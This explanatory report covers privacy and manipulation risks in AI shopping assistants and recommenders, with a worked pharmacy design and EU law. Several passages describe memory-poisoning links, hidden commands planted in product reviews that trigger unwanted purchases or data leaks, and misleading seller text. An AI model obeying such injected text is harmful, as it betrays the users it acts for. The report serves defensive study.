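Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an assistant's memory. Unlike data poisoning, it doesn't depend on training the model. It affects only one person's assistant and lasts until someone deletes the planted memory.

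Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. Some later reports mistakenly give 50 as the number of companies. All the companies were real businesses. Several prompts promoted health or finance sites, and one came from a security vendor. Free software and website plugins make the buttons easy to add.

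The report doesn't show that the buttons changed anyone's recommendations. *MemSecBench* (2026) separates the steps between a planted memory and harm: the assistant has to write the memory, keep it, recall it later, base an answer on it and then act. Microsoft observed attempts at the first step and demonstrated, with a made-up website, that an assistant could save the site as a trusted source. It didn't measure how many people clicked, how often assistants saved the entry or what they recommended afterwards. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a contract on poisoned advice is hypothetical.

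Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. Copilot's safeguards include filters for known injection patterns, separation of user instructions from outside content, continuous monitoring, and a page where users can see and delete saved memories. Microsoft gives no test results for these safeguards. It advises users to check where such buttons lead before clicking, and security teams to search for links to AI assistants that contain words like "remember".

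Separating outside content from user instructions may not help much against these buttons, because the planted text arrives in the box where the user normally types. The assistant has to detect that the text came from a link.

### Product text aimed at shopping agents

A shopping agent searches, compares and sometimes buys on a person's behalf, so it must read a lot of text that sellers control. Wang and colleagues tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on an existing simulated online shop called OneStopMarket. They hid commands only in places that ordinary reviewers and sellers can edit. These indirect injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Attacks on the user, such as unwanted purchases or leaked personal details, worked about half the time and usually left the original task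 intact, so a user who checked only whether the shopping was done would probably notice nothing.

Newer models resist fixed attacks well but can be much more vulnerable to attacks that adapt to their behaviour. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), prewritten injections succeeded against seven models in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text up to 64 times in response to the agent's actions, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that even the most robust models remain vulnerable to a strong attacker.

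Sellers can manipulate an assistant with misleading product text, even if it contains no commands. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting web pages so that AI systems mention them more. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a seller uses GEO to promote an unsuitable product. For each of 600 shopping requests, they rewrote one seller's page and left every other source truthful. Some rewrites claimed a feature the product lacked, some left out a drawback, and others presented the seller's page as an independent buying guide.

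In tests on models including Gemma 4 31B, the rewrites made the unsuitable product reach the top three more often, by up to 83 percentage points. A prompt that demanded clear support for important claims reduced the effect by up to 15 points. Having the model list the evidence for and against each claim before ranking the products reduced it by up to 39 points, but the problem remained serious. The test starts after the search step, so it doesn't measure how often a search would find a doctored page. A search engine may not remove such a page, though. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that search systems filter out old-fashioned spam but not text aimed at the language model.

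Even a single sentence that may be true can change which product a model chooses. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models two near-identical products, added a sentence to one of them and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For headphones, GPT-4o accepted a price about 20% higher when the sentence said that audio experts recommended the product, and 13% higher when it called the product a best-seller with over 10,000 buyers. A claim that only a few were left added under 2%. Claude Sonnet's premium for the expert claim was also under 2%, though mainly because the model was so sensitive to price.

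The other models included GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku, Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these are now old, and real shopping involves more than two products. But the experiment shows why some influence is hard to classify as an attack. An expert recommendation is useful information if it is true, and the agent usually can't check whether it is.

### What software can enforce

An instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas code outside the model can withhold a record or block a payment regardless of what the model outputs. Common design measures differ a lot in how much they rely on the model following instructions.

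| Measure | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No other customer's data in a shared prompt | The software that builds the prompt | Traces in a fine-tuned model |
| Access checks outside the model | The database | Data that the user's own assistant passes on |
| Separating untrusted text from instructions | Often the model; software if it limits what that text can trigger | False or persuasive product claims |
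| Confirmation and a recorded source for each memory | Software, plus the user's attention | Entries that users approve without reading |
| Narrow permissions | Software | Bad advice, and harm within the limits |
| Instructions not to overshare | The model | Indirect clues |

Leaving other customers' data out of the prompt is the surest defence against the ItemMem and RecInertia attacks, since a model can't repeat an example it never received. The shop could use invented customers as examples instead, although the recommendations might get worse. He et al. suggest differentially private prompts, which they expect to reduce recommendation quality too.

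There is good evidence for putting access checks outside the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that leading models consistently fail tests of who may see what, and do worse as conversations get longer. *MemLeak* (2026) found a similar contrast for forgotten facts. Memory systems that really deleted text records leaked almost nothing, while one that left the records in place and relied on the model not to mention them leaked 17%. (Deletion worked less well when the system kept photos from which the fact could be inferred.)

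Software checks fail too if they don't cover every route to the data. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), looking up records by identifier returned all 164 that should have been out of reach, and searching returned 44% of them. Checks also depend on correct labels. *AIM* (2026) lets only the owner retrieve private memories, but the system first has to classify each memory as private or public, and anyone can read a private memory that it labels public.

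Access checks can't stop Dev's own assistant from telling a hotel too much, because the assistant is allowed to read his records. Huang and colleagues suggest giving the model only the memories a task needs and asking the user before it sends a revealing reply, but they didn't test either idea. Another option is to filter what agents write. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a filter on the internal messages and memory of multi-agent systems cut leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell by 4.7 percentage points.

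The evidence for separating data from instructions is weaker. Marking a web page as untrusted and telling the model to ignore any commands in it still relies on the model to comply. A stricter design would have one component read the page and fill in fixed fields such as price and weight, and that component would be unable to buy anything or save a memory. This would stop most commands from reaching the component that acts, but the seller could still lie about the weight.

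The software can hold each new memory until the user approves it. *memorywire* (2026) describes such a design, in which the code also checks that the memory belongs to the agent whose memories are under review. Users would then be asked whether to remember a company, which should defeat many of the buttons Microsoft found, provided people read what they approve. Recording each memory's source also makes it possible to delete everything that came from a bad link. In the shared-memory test, the system correctly recorded an entry's origin in all 50 four-step chains.

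Permissions limit the damage when other defences fail. OpenAI has shown controls that stop a Dot from spending more than a set amount, according to Infobae. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, though Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that its default setting prompts for only some actions. Limits on actions can't protect the advice itself, so an agent with a $100 limit can still be manipulated into recommending the wrong $80 torch. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that only had to change Claude Sonnet 5's answer succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 8% for those that had to change something on a site.

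## Choosing protections for a commercial service

Suppose an online pharmacy in the EU has two million customers. It sells medicines, toiletries and baby products, and it lets other companies sell supplements on its site. Product pages show public "often bought together" lists, signed-in customers get personal recommendations, and a chat assistant answers questions about products and orders. All figures about the pharmacy are illustrative.

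The service's most sensitive asset is its record of who ordered which medicine. The service also holds addresses, payment details, the assistant's conversations, and the tables and models it computes from orders. The recommendations need protection too, because a bad suggestion about medicines can injure someone.

The likely attackers are thieves with a stolen staff password, employees who are curious about people they know, sellers who want their supplements recommended, and people who watch the public lists.

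### Ranking the risks

The pharmacy starts with rough guesses about how likely each kind of exposure is and how many customers it would affect.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Customers exposed | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the order database | 2% | 2,000,000 | 40,000 |
| A software fault shows customers each other's pages | 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| The assistant reveals health details to the wrong person | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
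| An employee looks up people they know | 90% | 40 | 36 |
| An observer infers purchases from the public lists | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Someone runs a membership attack on the personal recommender | 1% | 100 | 1 |

If any one of these guesses were wrong by a factor of ten, the middle rows might change order, but theft would still rank first and the membership attack last.

The expected numbers don't measure how much each person suffers. An employee who looks up a former partner's prescriptions may harm that person more than a thief who sells two million addresses harms any one of the people listed, so the pharmacy moves insiders up to second place. It puts manipulation third because, although manipulation exposes nobody's data, it can endanger customers' health. For example, a seller could get St John's wort recommended on the contraceptive pill's page, and St John's wort can make the pill less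 effective.

The pharmacy names attacks using the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which gives each type an identifier, such as NISTAML.033 for membership inference. Common names help the pharmacy compare suppliers, but the taxonomy would be a poor checklist on its own. It covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data and leaves out ordinary software faults, which account for the two largest numbers in the table.

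Shops are exposed to poisoning because every customer supplies training data. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over training, but their documented cases all involve systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them: a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

### Keeping less data

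The pharmacy's cheapest protection is to keep medicines, pregnancy tests and similar products out of the recommender's data. A pharmacist writes the suggestions for those pages instead. An attacker can't extract a medicine purchase from a model or list that never used it, though other purchases may still hint at an illness. The pharmacy expects to lose about 15% of the sales that recommendations bring in.

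This is an example of data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Deciding how much of the remaining history to use is harder.

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega and colleagues (2020) limited recommenders to a fixed number of each user's past ratings. A limit of 15 ratings withheld 79% of the data on average, and a limit of seven withheld 90%. Recommendations got worse with less data, but the loss was small compared with the differences in accuracy between users. A form of matrix factorisation worked better with limited data than a nearest-neighbour method.

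People with varied tastes may need more history than others. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, therefore looked for the smallest part I of each user's history H that satisfied

quality with I ÷ quality with H ≥ η

where η is the share of quality to preserve. One of their methods, greedy removal, starts with the whole history, deletes the interaction whose loss does least damage, and repeats until any further deletion would break the limit. The table shows how much history the best method had to keep with two item-to-item recommenders.

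| Recommender | Quality to preserve | Netflix | MovieLens | Million Song Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 98% | 49% | 61% | 67% |
| EASE | 100% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| ItemKNN | 98% | 27% | 16% | 49% |
| ItemKNN | 100% | 92.5% | 99.9% | 88.2% |

The 100% rows reflect the measure more than users' needs. Leysen and colleagues estimated quality from the recommender's own full-history list, so any change to the order of its top items counted as a loss. They also tested the shortened histories on interactions they had held back. On the Netflix data, halving the history lowered EASE's ranking score only from 0.382 to 0.375, still well above ItemKNN's 0.324 with the full history.

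Greedy removal also takes a lot of computation. With EASE at 98%, it needed between 834 and 6,258 trial recommendations per user, depending on the dataset. Because it removes the least informative interactions, it may leave the most revealing purchases in place.

The pharmacy chooses a simpler rule and bases personal recommendations only on the last 12 months of purchases. Before launch, it tests this against using the full history and accepts a loss of up to 2%. Both studies shortened the history given to a model that was already trained, so they don't show how well a model would work if the pharmacy also trained it on less history.

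### A proof for the public lists

No access rule can protect lists that everyone is allowed to read, so the pharmacy uses differential privacy for them. It needs only counts of products bought together, and adding noise to those is much simpler than training a whole model privately. Once a year, it does the following:

1. It picks at most ten pairs of products from each customer's purchases that year, leaving out anything the customer returned.
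2. For each of the 32 million possible pairs among the 8,000 remaining products, it counts the customers and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10.
3. It publishes only pairs with a noisy count above 200, and orders each list by those counts.

One customer can change the counts by at most ten in total, so noise with a scale of 10/ε gives user-level differential privacy. Here ε = 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly matters for a pair with 400 buyers. For a pair that nobody bought, the chance that noise alone exceeds 200 is ½ × e^(−20), or about one in a billion. Across all 32 million pairs, the chance that a false pair appears is about 3%.

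The drawbacks are that the lists are up to a year out of date and favour bestsellers. Quarterly lists with the same yearly ε would need four times as much noise. To keep false pairs equally rare, a pair would then need about 800 buyers in three months instead of 200 in a year. Even with yearly lists, someone who shops there for five years has a total ε of 5, which only weakly hides whether they were ever a customer. The pharmacy accepts this because being one of its two million customers is not very sensitive information.

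The threshold also makes manipulation more expensive. A seller who wants a supplement on the page of an unrelated product needs about 200 fake customers who buy both and keep them. At €20 a pair that costs at most €4,000, so a determined seller could still do it. A pharmacist therefore checks every list before publication. This is necessary even without an attacker, because people with colds often buy paracetamol together with a cold remedy that also contains it, and anyone who took full doses of both could overdose. (The pharmacist's check must not rely on individual customers' records, or the guarantee would no longer cover the lists.)

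### Personal recommendations and the assistant

The pharmacy doesn't use differential privacy for its personal recommender because the model never leaves the company, and the few employees who can open it can already read the orders. Outsiders see only their own recommendation lists. The noise that differential privacy adds would make recommendations worse for everyone, and it would mainly protect against an attack that the pharmacy ranked last. If the pharmacy ever gave the model to another company, it would have to reconsider this decision.

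The pharmacy chooses an item-to-item model, which has no embedding for each customer, and retrains it from scratch every weekend. Retraining takes one night. When a customer asks for erasure, the pharmacy deletes their history from the recommender at once, and the next retraining removes its effect on the model. A service with hundreds of times as much data might have to use one of the unlearning methods instead.

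The assistant can fetch only the signed-in customer's records, and software outside the model checks permission. It never receives other customers' histories as examples, and it keeps no memory of health topics between conversations. It can't place orders, so a command hidden in a supplement's description can't make it buy anything. Customers have to repeat information more often and complete purchases themselves, which makes the assistant less convenient than a competitor's.

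### Faults outside the model

Ordinary software faults can expose a customer's full record without anyone having to infer it. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in the software connecting the company's servers to a cache, a fast temporary store of user data.

The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request could receive it, even if that request was for a different user. Usually this caused an error, but if the reply was the type of data the server expected, the server treated it as valid. At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that accidentally caused many more cancellations.

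The bug may also have exposed payment information, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached someone else. It fixed the bug and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. Differential privacy or federated training would have made no difference, because the bug did not involve the language model.

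The pharmacy adds the same check, which takes well under a millisecond. It also looks for other common faults:

- **Wrong access rights.** If an order page's address ends in the order number, a customer might change one digit and see a stranger's order. The server must check who owns the order every time, and automated tests should try to open one account's pages from another.
- **Stored pages.** A delivery network that keeps copies of web pages may show one customer's recommendations to the next visitor. The pharmacy marks every personal page as one that the network must not store.
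- **Logs.** Engineers may record searches and assistant conversations to diagnose errors, then forget that the logs exist when a customer asks for erasure. The pharmacy removes customer numbers from logs and deletes them after 30 days.
- **Shared identifiers.** If the courier, the email service and an advertising partner all receive the same customer number, any two of them can combine their records. Each should get a different random number.
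- **Insiders.** Customer service staff can open a record only while that customer has an open order or complaint. A manager reviews unusual look-ups, and exporting many records takes two people's approval. This slows down some enquiries.

The next table sets out the whole design. "Proof" means a mathematical guarantee, "test" means people have tried to break the measure, and "trust" means it depends on staff or suppliers behaving as they should.

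| Threat | Measures | Assurance | Main cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of order records | Separate databases, two-step staff logins, encryption, deletion of old data | Test and trust | Staff time | Whatever a stolen login can open |
| Customers see each other's data | Ownership checks on every request and cache reply | Test | Engineering time | Faults that the tests miss |
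| Insider look-ups | Access tied to open cases, reviewed logs | Trust | Slower customer service | Misuse of records that staff need |
| Inference from public lists, including membership inference (NISTAML.033) | No medicines, capped and noisy counts | Proof, if the software is correct | Old lists that favour bestsellers | Predictions from general patterns; weaker protection over many years |
| Membership inference on the personal recommender | No medicines, a model that stays in-house, attack tests | Test and trust | Some lost sales | Insiders and better attacks |
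| Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) | A cap per customer, no returned goods, a pharmacist's check | Test and trust | A pharmacist's time | Harmless-looking promotion by sellers who pay |
| Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | An assistant that can't buy or change anything | Test | Less convenience | False claims about products |
| Leaks through the assistant (NISTAML.036) | Access checks outside the model, no health memory | Test | Repeated questions | Shared devices and indirect clues |

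### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, leaves most technical choices to the company. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing. Article 25 requires data protection by design, with default settings that use only the data necessary for each purpose. Neither article mentions differential privacy. How much data is "necessary" is also unclear, because the law doesn't set a value for η. In the Netflix tests with EASE, it could be half of a person's history if η is 98%, or nearly all of it if η is 100%.

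Health data needs extra justification, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines reveal health data even when no prescription is needed. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at collection, the stricter rule covers all of it, according to an earlier ruling cited by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together national regulators. The pharmacy therefore labels medicine orders at checkout and sends them to a separate database.

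Customers have a right to have their personal data erased under Article 17 of the GDPR, although the pharmacy may keep records that other laws require it to hold. Whether this right covers a trained model depends on whether the model is anonymous, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data.

According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or getting it through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider whether the company has tested the model against attacks such as membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks tried. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one.

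A model designed to provide personal data about people in its training data can't be anonymous. That probably includes any recommender with an embedding for each customer, because its purpose is to predict those customers' tastes. The pharmacy's item-to-item model could more plausibly count as anonymous, but the pharmacy treats it as personal data because weekly retraining is easier than proving that it is anonymous.

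The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would make the test more precise. Data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. To judge an inference, a company can compare versions of the output made with and without that person's data. If the inference can be drawn equally well from both, it comes from general patterns and doesn't count against anonymity. Differential privacy limits how much the two versions can differ, so the pharmacy's public lists have a good chance of passing.

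One successful identification in a large dataset can be enough for the data to fail the anonymisation test, but the attacker must have good reason to believe the result. The EDPB gives the example of someone who infers every employee's salary, gets one right and can't tell which. That doesn't count, for much the same reason that a membership attack with many false positives is weak. Under the draft, a supplier working on a retailer's behalf must also treat customer records as personal data if the retailer can identify the people in them. The GDPR therefore still applies to conversations sent to the assistant's supplier with the names removed. The text may still change following the consultation, which ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

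A fault like OpenAI's would also trigger reporting duties. Companies must report a breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. In October 2026, EU governments backed a change that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The change is not yet law because the governments still have to negotiate it with the European Parliament.

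A company that misuses personal data can lose the model it trained on that data. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that EU regulators can order a company to erase training data or retrain a model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models in several settlements. In 2021 it required this of Everalbum, which had trained facial recognition on customers' photos. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face images from its shops and any algorithms developed from them. Neither case involved a recommender, but a company that trained one on unlawfully obtained purchase data could face a similar order.

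The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes software that generates recommendations, but its main security duties, which cover data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, apply only to high-risk systems. The high-risk list includes systems that rank job applicants but not ordinary shopping and media recommenders. The pharmacy's assistant could also count as high-risk if it gave advice that made it a medical device requiring outside certification, which is another reason to send requests for such advice to a pharmacist. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Act has separate cybersecurity requirements for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who may include the assistant's supplier.

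### Access control as the default

*RecPS* (He et al.) notes that most companies that run recommenders rely mainly on access control because it leaves the data and the recommendations intact. This priority is sensible because stolen logins and faulty permission checks can expose complete records of thousands of people, whereas many published inference attacks need information that outsiders don't have. A small shop with one security engineer should have that person fix permissions before working on private training. Private training can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For example, the epsilon calculation may leave out part of the process.

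He and colleagues consider access control insufficient, citing insiders, system vulnerabilities and attacks through a model's normal interface. Access control also gives customers no measure of their risk, and it depends on every rule working every day. A fault at OpenAI, for example, let signed-in users receive other people's data through ordinary requests.

The best argument against making access control the default is that it can't protect anything a company publishes. The EDPB's draft similarly says of data in general that access restrictions help but don't make it anonymous by themselves.

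For most companies, access control is the right default for data and models that stay inside the company, provided they also delete what they don't need. Public lists, and models or embeddings that go to other companies, need protection that still works when the recipient is hostile. A bookshop could start by removing sensitive subjects and requiring a minimum number of buyers for each list. A clinic that needs to hide who its patients are has a much stronger reason to train privately, even if its recommendations get noticeably worse.
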